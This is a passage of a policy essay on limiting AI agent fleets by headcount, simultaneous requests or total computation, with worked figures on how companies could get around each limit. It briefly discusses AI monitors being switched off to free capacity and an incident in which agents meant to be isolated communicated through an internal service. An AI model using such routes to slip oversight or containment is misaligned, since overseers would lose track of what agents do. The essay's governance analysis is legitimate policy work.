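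**Subagents classed as tools.** An agent's software often presents a subagent as a tool. The agent sends an instruction and later receives text, as it would from a web search. If the rule doesn't count tools, each of the 500 agents can delegate its work to two subagents and wait for their results. The 1,000 subagents then do what the 1,000 original agents did. With enough chips, the company could run ten subagents per agent, which would give 5,000 working histories under a limit of 500.

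The best reply is to count every process that calls a model, however the company labels it. This includes the subagents if each runs as its own process, but the company could run many of them from a single process and report fewer agents. The regulator would then have to count the calls instead, and limiting how many are in progress at once means limiting simultaneous requests.

A rule this broad would also cover software that nobody thinks of as an agent, such as a search tool that uses a small model to rank its results. More seriously, it would cover the AI monitors that read other agents' transcripts. A company at its limit could then switch off a monitor to run another research agent. An exemption for monitors would remove that incentive, but the regulator would have to decide which calls to a model count as monitoring.

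The company can also reduce the time its agents spend waiting, though in the reference fleet this recovers only part of the lost output. If each of the 500 agents had a second task to work on while its tools ran, and so never paused, the fleet would reach the ceiling of 25,000 tokens a second, about 63 percent of its old output. But with two tasks in one history, the model has to process the text of both, and the context window fills up sooner.

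Real agents wait much more, which leaves more room to make up the loss. With the average times in the coding traces, 500 agents that never paused would have 500 requests in progress, more than the roughly 400 from a thousand busy agents. Time spent waiting for people may matter even more. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying its Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". If a session works 20 percent of the time, half as many sessions could do the same work if each worked 40 percent of the time.

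A company could meet a limit on the number of agents without doing less work by having people answer agents' questions faster, or by letting agents continue without an answer. The second option is cheaper, so the limit could lead the company to remove some of the human checks it was meant to protect.

A regulator could respond by limiting the share of time each agent may spend generating text. If 500 agents may each generate text at most 80 percent of the time, they will have at most 400 requests in progress on average. This makes the rule a limit on the average number of simultaneous requests.

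**A larger model for each agent.** A headcount includes each agent once, whether it runs on a small model or a very large one. Suppose the company moves its 500 agents to a model with 200 billion active parameters, twice as many as before, and adds enough chips per agent to keep the speed at 50 tokens a second. The fleet writes half as much text, but each token takes twice as much computation, so the total is still 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

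It is less certain that the fleet would get as much work done. It would complete about 864,000 requests a day, so each request would have to advance its task twice as far as before. A better model might manage that on hard research problems and gain almost nothing on routine ones. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that very large groups of agents will make AI much more intelligent, points out that what each agent contributes has to be measured separately from the number of agents. He was discussing OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. He is warning against being impressed by a large number of agents, but his point also gives regulators a reason not to be reassured by a small number. If returns to extra agents diminish as quickly as he argues, a company might lose little by exchanging half its agents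 for a better model.

The regulator could weight each agent by the size of its model, so that an agent on the larger model counted as two. The fleet's computation shows where this leads:

computation per second = agents × share of time generating × tokens per second × 2 × active parameters

The original fleet uses 1,000 × 0.8 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹, or 8 × 10¹⁵, FLOP per second. A simple headcount limits only the number of agents. The rule against constant activity also limits the share of time they spend generating, and the weighting extends the limit to active parameters. Writing speed is still unlimited. If the regulator limits that too, the result is a limit on computation per second, which can be applied without counting agents.

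### A limit on the size of a group

A company can get around a headcount meant to slow research by using a larger model or keeping each agent busier. These changes matter less when the headcount is meant to contain a group, because 500 agents on a better model are still 500 participants, although each may be more dangerous. For containment, the relevant count is the number of working histories that can reach one another, whichever registrations they use. Under a limit on that count, a company could run any number of agents as long as it kept them in separate groups below a set size.

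The essay Keep the Future Human describes a hardware version of this idea, in which each AI chip can connect only to chips on an approved list. This would cap the number of chips in a communicating cluster, but that number is a poor measure of how many agents are in a group. At the reference fleet's rate, eight chips serve about 150 agents, and they could serve more with a smaller model. Agents on unconnected chips can also communicate through any service that both can use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated through an internal service, and restricting links between chips would probably not have blocked this.

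The incident also shows that a reported group size can be far from the real one. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated from one another, so under a limit on group size it could have reported, in good faith, tens of thousands of groups with one member each. The actual group had about 1,200 members. To enforce such a limit, an inspector would have to test which agents can exchange messages.

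## Limiting simultaneous requests

The repairs to a limit on the number of agents repeatedly became limits on requests, because an agent must send a request to get text from a model. A regulator could limit requests directly by capping the number a company may have in progress at any moment. The reference fleet has 800 requests in progress on average, so halving its allowance would leave it with 400.

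### What speaks for this unit

Commercial services already enforce such limits. Requests to a hosted model usually pass through a gateway, a program that checks who is calling, forwards the request to a server and returns the answer. LLM Gateway's *Concurrent Request Limits and Overload Protection* describes a service that gives each customer a number of slots. Each request holds a slot from when it arrives until the response finishes or the connection closes. If all the slots are full, the gateway refuses the request. The operator always knows the count and can enforce the limit without waiting for reports.

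The rule also needs no definition of an agent. A subagent's request takes a slot whether the company calls the subagent a worker or a tool, and an agent waiting for a person doesn't take one. The regulator still has to define when a request begins and ends, but that is much easier. Under DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, a request counts from when the customer sends it until the response is complete, no matter which of the customer's access keys it uses.

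An AI company's own agents may bypass the gateway that its customers use, so the rule would have to specify where requests are counted. The servers are a natural place, because their software has to track every request to form batches.

A limit on simultaneous requests would cover much more than research agents, as would a count of every process that calls a model. LLM Gateway applies a single limit to chat, content moderation, image generation, speech transcription and several other services combined. While it runs, a safety check on a small model uses as much of that limit as a research agent on the largest model.

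### Limits that providers impose now

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use. Rate limiting gets the highest rating for readiness, because all four providers in the review already use it commercially and changing a quota requires no new infrastructure. The readiness rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari judges rate limiting adequate against two of twelve kinds of adversary, partly adequate against four and not applicable to the other six. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

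The largest providers limit requests and tokens per minute. According to Ansari, Anthropic's limits in May 2026 ranged from 50 requests a minute for the lowest tier of customers to 4,000 for the highest. Anthropic's *Rate limits* now lists standard limits of 4,000 to 13,000 for Claude Opus 5.5, although new customers may start lower. The lowest standard tier therefore allows as many requests as the highest did in May. Providers set these limits to share out capacity and prevent abuse, so they have good reason to raise them when they have more chips.

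OpenAI's *Rate limits* also lists quotas per minute and per day, but none for requests in progress. Other providers limit simultaneous requests instead. DeepSeek allows each account 500 simultaneous requests to its v4-pro model, and offers more at no extra charge. In January 2025, DeepSeek had no fixed limit, which Willison (2025) found surprising. DeepInfra's *Rate limits* and LLMBase's *Rate limits* describe similar limits at smaller companies.

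| Provider | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Requests in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,000 to 13,000 | 2 to 10 million read, 0.4 to 2 million written | No limit listed, except on queued batch jobs |
| OpenAI | Varies by model and customer | Varies by model and customer | No limit listed |
| DeepSeek | No limit listed | No limit listed | 500 for v4-pro, 2,500 for flash |
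| DeepInfra | No limit | No limit listed | 200 for each model |
| LLM Gateway, pay-as-you-go | Varies by tier | No limit listed | 100 to 2,000 |
| LLMBase | No limit | No limit listed | 20 |

Some of these details would matter in a rule for pacing. DeepInfra's limit applies to each model separately, so a customer who uses two models can have 400 requests in progress. If the rule worked the same way, a company could double its allowance by splitting its agents between two versions of the same model. DeepInfra sets no limit for customers who rent dedicated chips, whose position is closer to that of an AI company running its own agents.

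### Why a limit per minute misses long requests

A quota of requests per minute restricts how often requests start, but not how long they last. LLM Gateway gives the example of 600 requests a minute that each take two minutes, which by Little's law leaves 1,200 open at once. LLMBase uses the same law to calculate how many requests a customer can complete under a limit on simultaneous requests. With 20 slots, a customer can complete 1,200 requests a minute if each takes one second, but only 40 if each takes thirty.

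The reference fleet starts 1,200 requests a minute. If a regulator cut this to 600, the company could double the length of each request, from 40 seconds to 80 and from 2,000 tokens to 4,000. It would still have 800 requests in progress and write 40,000 tokens a second. The agents would have to do more between tool uses, which suits some tasks better than others, but long stretches of reasoning are common in research.

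Current models allow requests far longer than that. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5 a maximum output of 128,000 tokens and a speed of 52.8 tokens a second, so one request can last 40 minutes. Anthropic's highest standard tier allows 10,000 requests a minute to this model. If every request ran to the maximum length, that quota alone would allow about 400,000 requests to run at once.

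Anthropic's separate quota for output tokens prevents this. The quota is 2 million tokens a minute, which at the same speed keeps the average number of requests in progress to about 630. The reference fleet writes 2.4 million tokens a minute, so it would slightly exceed the quota for a single customer in that tier. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so a regulator could copy this limit too. But it would then be limiting how much text the fleet writes, which is close to limiting computation.

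### What the limit bounds

A limit on simultaneous requests restricts the amount of text only through a product of three terms:

tokens written ≤ simultaneous requests × tokens per second per request × time

With a limit of 400 simultaneous requests, each producing 50 tokens a second, the reference fleet could write at most 1.73 billion tokens a day, half of what it wrote before. But the limit doesn't restrict how many tokens each request produces per second. A company can raise that rate by having the model write several texts within one request, or by writing each text faster.

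### Putting more work into one request

OpenAI advises customers who have used up their requests per minute, but not their tokens per minute, to put several tasks into each request. Under a limit on simultaneous requests, how much this helps depends on how the server handles the tasks. If the model solves two problems in a prompt one after the other, the request takes about twice as long and occupies its slot throughout. Combining the problems saves a little time because the server reads shared instructions only once. Longer outputs also work well against a limit on requests per minute, but they too keep a slot occupied for longer.

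OpenAI also describes a way to send a list of separate prompts in a single request. A server can process those prompts in parallel, adding a token to each text at every step. If the reference fleet sent two prompts in each of its 400 permitted requests, the servers would generate 800 texts at once and the output would return to 40,000 tokens a second. The company would only have to pair up its agents' requests before sending them, without adding chips or using a faster model.

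A single request can also run several lines of reasoning on one problem. The server reads the problem once, then extends all the lines in the same batch. The lines differ because the model chooses some of its words at random or because each line has a different part of the problem. At the end, the model compares or combines the results and returns one answer. With four lines at 50 tokens a second each, one request produces 200 tokens a second.

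Four attempts at the same problem are usually less useful than one attempt at each of four different problems, because they often repeat one another. If parallel lines of reasoning divide the problem between them, they do much the same job as subagents, but within one request.

The remedy is to count sequences, the texts that the model is extending. Anthropic already does something similar for bulk jobs. A customer can send up to 100,000 requests in one batch, and each counts toward the limit on queued requests. The serving software has to distinguish sequences anyway, because it stores a history for each. But the gateway may receive only the outer request, so an inspector would have to rely on a count from inside the company's servers. Sequences are also a poor unit for some models. Diffusion language models, for example, revise a whole block of text at once, so one sequence can gain many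 tokens in a single step.

### Half the requests at twice the speed

Suppose the regulator counts each sequence as one request and sets the limit at 400. The company responds by serving the same model at 100 tokens a second instead of 50.

| Quantity | Before the limit | Limit of 400, same speed | Limit of 400, double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write 2,000 tokens | 40 s | 40 s | 20 s |
| Full cycle, including 10 s of tool use | 50 s | 50 s | 30 s |
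| Agents | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |
| New requests per second | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Simultaneous requests, on average | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Output tokens per second | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Requests completed per day | 1.73 million | 0.86 million | 1.73 million |

Each request now takes 20 seconds. An agent spends two-thirds of its 30-second cycle waiting for the model, so 600 agents have 400 requests in progress on average. Because each agent finishes its cycle faster, the 600 start 20 requests a second, as the original thousand did, and complete the same amount of work.

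Because 400 is an average, a strict ceiling would sometimes delay a request. The company could deal with this by running about 650 agents and keeping a short queue of uncounted requests in its own software, so that one would nearly always be ready when a slot became free. DeepSeek's definition does not count requests in such a queue, because it starts the count when the customer sends the request.

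### How servers write faster

Speculative decoding reduces the delay of writing one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say four, and the large model checks them all together. Checking is faster than writing because the tokens already exist, so the server can fetch the large model's parameters once for the whole draft instead of once per token. The server keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check and replaces the failed token with one from the large model. If all four pass, the check also produces a fifth.

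This need not change the quality of the text. Suppose the small model would choose "cat" as the next word 60 percent of the time and the large model 45 percent of the time. The server accepts a drafted "cat" three times out of four, which lowers its frequency to 45 percent. When the server rejects the word, it picks a replacement from the words that the small model proposes less often than the large model would. Each word then has the same probability of appearing as if the large model had written all the text.

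If each drafted token has probability a of passing, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens, one check yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is about 3.4. The speed rises by less than that, because drafting takes time too. The method also works best in small batches. With short inputs, an H100 runs out of spare arithmetic at about 300 tokens per step, and 200 requests with four drafted tokens each already exceed that.

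Faster memory also eases this bottleneck. Cerebras (2026), which makes AI processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, puts 44 gigabytes of memory directly on its latest processor and says it can fetch 43.2 petabytes a second, roughly 13,000 times the rate of an H100. The company claims to be up to 30 times faster than GPU services. A speedup well below 13,000 is to be expected, since those services spread a model over many GPUs and memory isn't the only source of delay.

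Nvidia also has a chip of this type, from its deal with the chip company Groq. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with 31 billion parameters needs around 62 of them, and a very large model needs more than a thousand.

Companies already sell speedups larger than a doubling. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers some Claude models at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, which would take Opus 5 from 52.8 to about 130 tokens a second. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) says this is five times the speed of Opus 4.8 in fast mode, though Er writes for Cerebras.

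Special hardware may not be necessary. Seven weeks later, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported a speed-up of up to eight times for OpenAI's newer model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

Smaller models run faster still. Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-120B. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 for Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's new hardware, compared with 870 for the next-fastest public service. That is the only independent measurement among these records, and the comparison favors Nvidia's hardware because the test sent one request at a time to a private server, while the competing services were also handling other customers' requests. Most of the other figures are vendors' maximums, so typical speeds are probably lower.

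Even so, at 750 tokens a second, a limit of 400 requests would permit 300,000 tokens a second, seven and a half times the reference fleet's original output. To hold the fleet to half its original output, the regulator would have to set the limit at about 27 requests. A limit of 400 would also be a poor way to contain a group of agents. Each request would take less than 3 seconds and be followed by 10 seconds of tool use, so about 1,900 agents could share the 400 slots.

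Companies have other reasons to want this speed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI already uses the service in its own research and says that teams could complete several rounds of experiments in a workday instead of leaving one to run overnight. A company that buys the speed for research can also do more work under the same limit on simultaneous requests.

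### What the extra speed costs

An operator can also raise the speed by putting fewer requests in each batch, but then each chip produces less text. To see how much less, suppose the original fleet runs on 52 H100s, about the number estimated earlier, split into four groups of 13. Each group has its own copy of the model and processes a batch of 200 requests. The model's parameters occupy 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Suppose also that the stored history of each request occupies 2 gigabytes.

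To add one token to every text in its batch, a group has to fetch the parameters once and all 200 histories, a total of 600 gigabytes. At 30 terabytes a second, about 70 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum, this takes 20 milliseconds, so each request gets 50 tokens a second. With only 50 requests in the batch, the group fetches 300 gigabytes and each request gets 100 tokens a second. But the group then produces half as much text, because it handles a quarter as many requests at twice the speed, so the company needs twice as many groups to produce the same amount.

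| Quantity | Batches of 200 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Data fetched per step | 600 GB | 300 GB |
| Tokens per second per request | 50 | 100 |
| Groups of 13 chips | 4 | 8 |
| Simultaneous requests | 800 | 400 |
| Output tokens per second | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GPU-hours per day | 1,248 | 2,496 |
| Computation per day (FLOP) | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²⁰ |

Smaller batches can't raise the speed indefinitely. Even a group serving a single request would have to fetch all the parameters for every token, so it could not exceed about 150 tokens a second.

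The company could instead spread each copy of the model over more chips. If it rearranged the same 52 chips into two groups of 26, each group could fetch data twice as fast and serve 200 requests at 100 tokens a second. This would restore the full output if the chips in a group didn't have to exchange results many times for each token. Those exchanges don't get faster when more chips take part. If the exchanges added 4 milliseconds per token in both arrangements, the speed would rise by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2, and the fleet would keep about 86 percent of its output.

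Prices give a rough idea of what it costs to provide extra speed. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6, customers paid up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of only twice the standard one for the same gain. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's page, says fast mode "allocates more compute per request", whereas Anthropic says only that it runs the same model faster. Prices also depend on what customers will pay, so these figures are weak evidence about chip use, but they suggest that a company could more than double a model's speed without a prohibitive increase in cost.

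Specialised chips might change the balance again. Cerebras says its new system is faster than the previous one and produces up to ten times as much text per watt. If independent tests confirm this, a company could gain speed and save electricity by replacing its older hardware.

A company that escapes a limit on requests may therefore run into a limit on computation, depending on how the regulator measures computation. Smaller batches double the GPU-hours in this example but leave the number of FLOP unchanged, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for memory. With speculative decoding, the large model in the earlier example does the arithmetic for about five tokens to gain 3.4, so it uses about 50% more FLOP for each token it keeps, even if the chips finish sooner. An inspector might have trouble detecting that extra arithmetic. Ansari considered a mechanism to account for draft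 models but left it out of the taxonomy because he found no provider that offers one.

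## Limiting total computation

None of the ways around a limit on agents or requests reduced the computation used for a given piece of work. They would therefore not help the company if a regulator instead limited the reference fleet to half its daily computation.

Computation also requires physical hardware, which someone has to buy, house, power and cool. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that countries could check each other's use of computation because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and the most advanced development needs thousands of them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. They estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the reference fleet's 53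 chips would cost about $1.7 million. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory because the supply chain is concentrated, whereas software can create another agent in an instant.

### From training runs to everything a company runs

The computation thresholds governments have adopted so far apply to training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari points out that neither rule attaches any duty to the computation a company uses to run a model. A company may also cross either threshold if it accepts the obligations, so neither rule caps computation.

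The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Its definition of "compute" includes running models, but both thresholds depend only on the computation used to develop a system. Scher and colleagues kept the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling and added approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models.

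Thresholds chosen for training runs, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, don't transfer well to agents. At 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, the reference fleet would take about 40 years to reach that total. Thirty thousand agents, as many as Anthropic reported on its main research platform, would take about 16 months at the same rate per agent. A limit on running models therefore has to specify a period, such as a day or a month.

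A limit that left out inference would miss much of the computation that AI uses. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites figures showing that running models took 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and 65 percent of the energy Meta used for its language model in 2022. Most of that use presumably served customers, but the figures predate the large fleets of research agents.

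More recent proposals count the computation used both to train AI and to run it. *Keep the Future Human* describes an international agency that would oversee training and running, set legal limits on computation, and lower them as algorithms improve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its workloads in GPU-hours, including inference, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The proposal aims to limit the share of computation used for capabilities research, but the same log could support a limit on the total.

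### Which unit of computation

A plain count of FLOP gives every operation the same weight, although some take more memory and time than others. Computers store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Fewer bits give less precision, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains, but they take up less memory, and an H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

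Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. The reference fleet's model stores each parameter in two bytes, or 16 bits. If it also calculates in that format, the fleet performs no FLOP under a literal reading. A court would probably reject that reading, but better drafting would avoid the argument. One solution is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the speed of 16 H100s both ways in its definition of a chip cluster, as 15,840 trillion operations per second or 253,440 trillion "FLOP-bits" per second.

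GPU-hours are easier to log, but they depend heavily on how the company runs its chips. In the fleet's earlier arrangement, four groups of 13 H100s handled 200 requests each and together used 1,248 GPU-hours a day. If the company switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the model's parameters take up 100 gigabytes instead of 200, and each stored history takes up 1 gigabyte instead of 2. A group that serves 400 requests then has to fetch 500 gigabytes per step, which takes about 17 milliseconds. Two groups can therefore serve all 800 requests at 60 tokens a second, slightly faster than before, using 624 GPU-hours a day. The fleet still performs the same number of operations per token. If the model works as well with 8-bit numbers, the company can meet a GPU-hour limit half as large while its fleet does the same work.

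Newer chips create a similar problem, because a fast chip does more computation in an hour than a slow one. The usual correction is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the common method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of the H100, and notes that this leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, but it reads data from memory about 40 percent faster. It would therefore generate considerably more text for a fleet whose chips spend most of their time waiting for memory.

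This error is large in practice. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses an index that compares chips by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies that index to chip sales and reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start. A limit in H100-equivalents would have become looser by that amount without any change in the models.

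FLOP counts and GPU-hours also diverge for models that use only part of their parameters for each token. The FLOP count depends on the active parameters, but the chips have to hold the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2,000 gigabytes, whether 100 billion or 50 billion are active. In a large batch, different texts tend to need different parts of the model, so the server has to fetch most of it at every step. Halving the active parameters therefore halves most of the arithmetic but reduces GPU-hours by a smaller proportion.

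The following table shows how five units respond when the fleet does the same work in a different way.

| Change | FLOP | GPU-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Tokens written | Memory occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | Same | About half | About half | Same | Half or less |
| Half as many active parameters, same total | About half | Lower, but more than half | Lower, but more than half | Same | Same |
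| Chips twice as fast in every respect | Same | Half | Same | Same | Same |
| Servers keep histories longer and reread less | Lower | Usually lower | Usually lower | Same | Higher |

Tokens are the most stable unit, but only because a token count ignores how much computation it takes to produce each token. A company under a limit on tokens could switch to a much larger model, as it could under a limit on agents. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same paragraph can count as more tokens for one model than for another.

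A meter outside the building can measure electricity use. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had the capacity of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 35 kilowatts for the reference fleet. But a meter can't distinguish the electricity used by research agents from that used for customer service, and a company that buys more efficient chips can do more computation under the same electricity limit.

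A limit on total computation needs a rule for idle chips. They perform no FLOP, but they add GPU-hours if the company counts all the chips it has reserved rather than only those with a job. Dean and Larsen list idle computation separately, as spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use, and give it 7 percent in their example. The rule has to define a chip as idle only when it has no assigned job, because a chip running a job at 15 percent utilisation is still in use, even though it spends most of each second waiting for data.

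### Half the computation, the same output

Suppose the regulator limits FLOP and cuts the reference fleet's daily allowance from about 6.9 × 10²⁰ to 3.5 × 10²⁰. The company has to switch off half its agents unless it has a newer, equally capable model with 50 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion. That model would need about half the computation per token, so the company could keep all its agents running.

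| Quantity | Before the limit | Half the computation, same model | Half the computation, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Computation per token (FLOP) | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Agents | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Simultaneous requests, on average | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Output tokens per second | 40,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Computation per day (FLOP) | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
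| Requests completed per day | 1.73 million | 0.86 million | 1.73 million |

With a better model, the fleet does all its old work within the new limit. Someone has to develop that model first, whereas a company can put two threads under one registration without one. If no such model exists, the fleet cannot do all its old work within the limit.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The estimate doesn't directly show how much less computation the resulting model needs to run.

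The table relies on the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter, which undercounts when histories are long. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the fuller formula:

computation per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × width × length of text

In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model with 119,000 tokens of history, the two terms were about equal. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,300 has about 50 billion parameters, half as many, but at that length it needs only 44 percent less computation per token. If the company instead keeps the layers and width but activates half the parameters, it saves only 26 percent. A regulator who counted the full computation would find the fleet over its limit in both cases, and the company would have to shorten the histories or use an even smaller model.

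Even a company without a better model might tolerate having its computing capacity halved. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a company had grown at that pace, halving its capacity would return it to the level of seven months earlier.

### Ways of needing less

Developers usually make a smaller model of similar ability by distillation. A large "teacher" model produces answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects examples of the resulting reductions in training computation and model size. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less training computation.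 In another, the student needed a fiftieth of the computation. The student's size matters more for a limit on running models, and the examples range from 40 percent smaller than the teacher to 7.5 times smaller.

Those two student models date from 2019 and 2020 and were tiny by current standards. A student also learns from its teacher's answers to particular kinds of questions. Research agents often face problems that nobody has posed before, and a student could do much worse than its teacher on these problems, even if it matches the teacher on standard tests.

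A company can also save computation without changing the model by storing more intermediate results. The coding traces suggest that companies already do most of this, since their servers had stored nearly all of a typical request's history. But requests contained an average of about 6,500 tokens that weren't stored, against a median of 875, so a minority of requests accounted for most of these tokens. Some were surely new material, such as files, and some may have been old history that the server had discarded and had to process again.

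Suppose each request in the reference fleet involves 6,500 fresh tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and the company cuts the fresh input to 875 tokens by storing histories for longer. This reduces the tokens processed per request from 8,500 to 2,875, and the fleet's computation by about two-thirds. At 2 gigabytes each, the histories of a thousand agents would take up 2,000 gigabytes. A limit on FLOP would encourage this longer storage, which a limit on chip memory would discourage.

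Routing saves computation by using a small model for the many easy steps in an agent's work. Deciding what to do after a failed experiment may need the best available model, but renaming a file doesn't. A program called a router chooses which model handles each step. If 56 percent of the fleet's tokens came from a model with 10 billion active parameters and the rest from the original model, the average would be about 50 billion active parameters per token, and computation would halve. The small model's mistakes would reduce the saving. If the large model had to redo a tenth of the small model's work, the company would need to route about 63 percent of the tokens to the small model to halve computation.

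The last method moves work from inference into training. A company can train a small model for much longer than usual, or train a model to find an answer in fewer attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the opposite exchange, in which a developer trains a model less and has it make more attempts at each problem. In a mathematics test they cite, ten times as many attempts improved the results as much as five times as much training. A company that did five times as much training could therefore get the same results with a tenth of the attempts. This helps only if its agents were already making many attempts.

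The extra training doesn't count against a limit that covers only inference, but under a limit on all computation, the company has to make up for it with the computation the smaller model saves. By the approximation that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model saves the reference fleet about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so the fleet would need almost 24 years to make up for the training. Thirty thousand agents would need less than ten months, and a million agents about nine days.

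Including training in the limit therefore blocks the exchange only for small fleets. It also does not address models that a company finished before the limit began or would have trained anyway for its customers.

### Legal repairs

Lawmakers face the same difficulty with training thresholds, because a developer who finds a way to train with less computation can stay below the threshold with an equally capable model. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways developers could do this and propose a fix for each. Their fixes don't depend on the US executive order that was still in force when they wrote.

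Their first case is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected data. They would count it towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training computation, arguing that smaller amounts rarely create new general abilities. A limit on total computation doesn't need this rule because it already counts every operation. The rule would also add little to a limit on inference alone, since even a small amount of fine-tuning might let a model that takes less computation to run take over routine steps.

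Their second case is distillation and other reuse of existing models. One of the two repairs they propose is to regulate any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, however little computation training the student required. This would stop a developer from avoiding regulation by training a large model, never releasing it, and selling only its students. The rule would also work well for limits on inference, because it determines which models are covered regardless of their size.

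The other repair is to lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, since reuse can save up to about ten times the computation. A limit on inference could similarly apply a multiplier to the student's operations. In the halved-computation example, each operation of the newer model would have to count double for the fleet to lose half its output, as the regulator intended. A standard multiplier of ten would instead cut the fleet to a tenth of its original output. The savings in the paper's examples range from 2.5-fold to 50-fold, so any standard multiplier will be badly wrong for some models. To set the right multiplier for a model, the regulator would have to test how capable the student is and work out how much computation an undistilled model of the same ability would need to do the same work.

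Their third case, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, does not apply to a limit on inference. This method saves between 20 and 76 percent of the training computation, but the enlarged model takes more computation to run than the original, so a limit on inference already discourages its use.

The fourth case is inference itself. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy use of computation at the time of answering into an equivalent amount of training. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per request instead of the usual 10¹¹. They treat this as equivalent to a hundred times more training, which brings the model to 10²⁶ and over the EU's threshold. (They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

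A limit on inference would need the conversion in the other direction, counting unusually heavy training against the limit. According to the paper, the conversion rate for mathematics and coding differs from the rate for other tasks. A limit on total computation avoids the conversion by adding training and inference together, but the sum hides an important difference, since an operation spent on training benefits every token the model later writes.

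### Whether a cap slows the search for savings

A cap might work better if it also slowed the research that finds these savings, because that research needs computation too. Barnett tested this idea on 36 past improvements to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Developers had used these improvements in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each improvement, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then checked how many of the improvements came from experiments that would have fitted under a cap.

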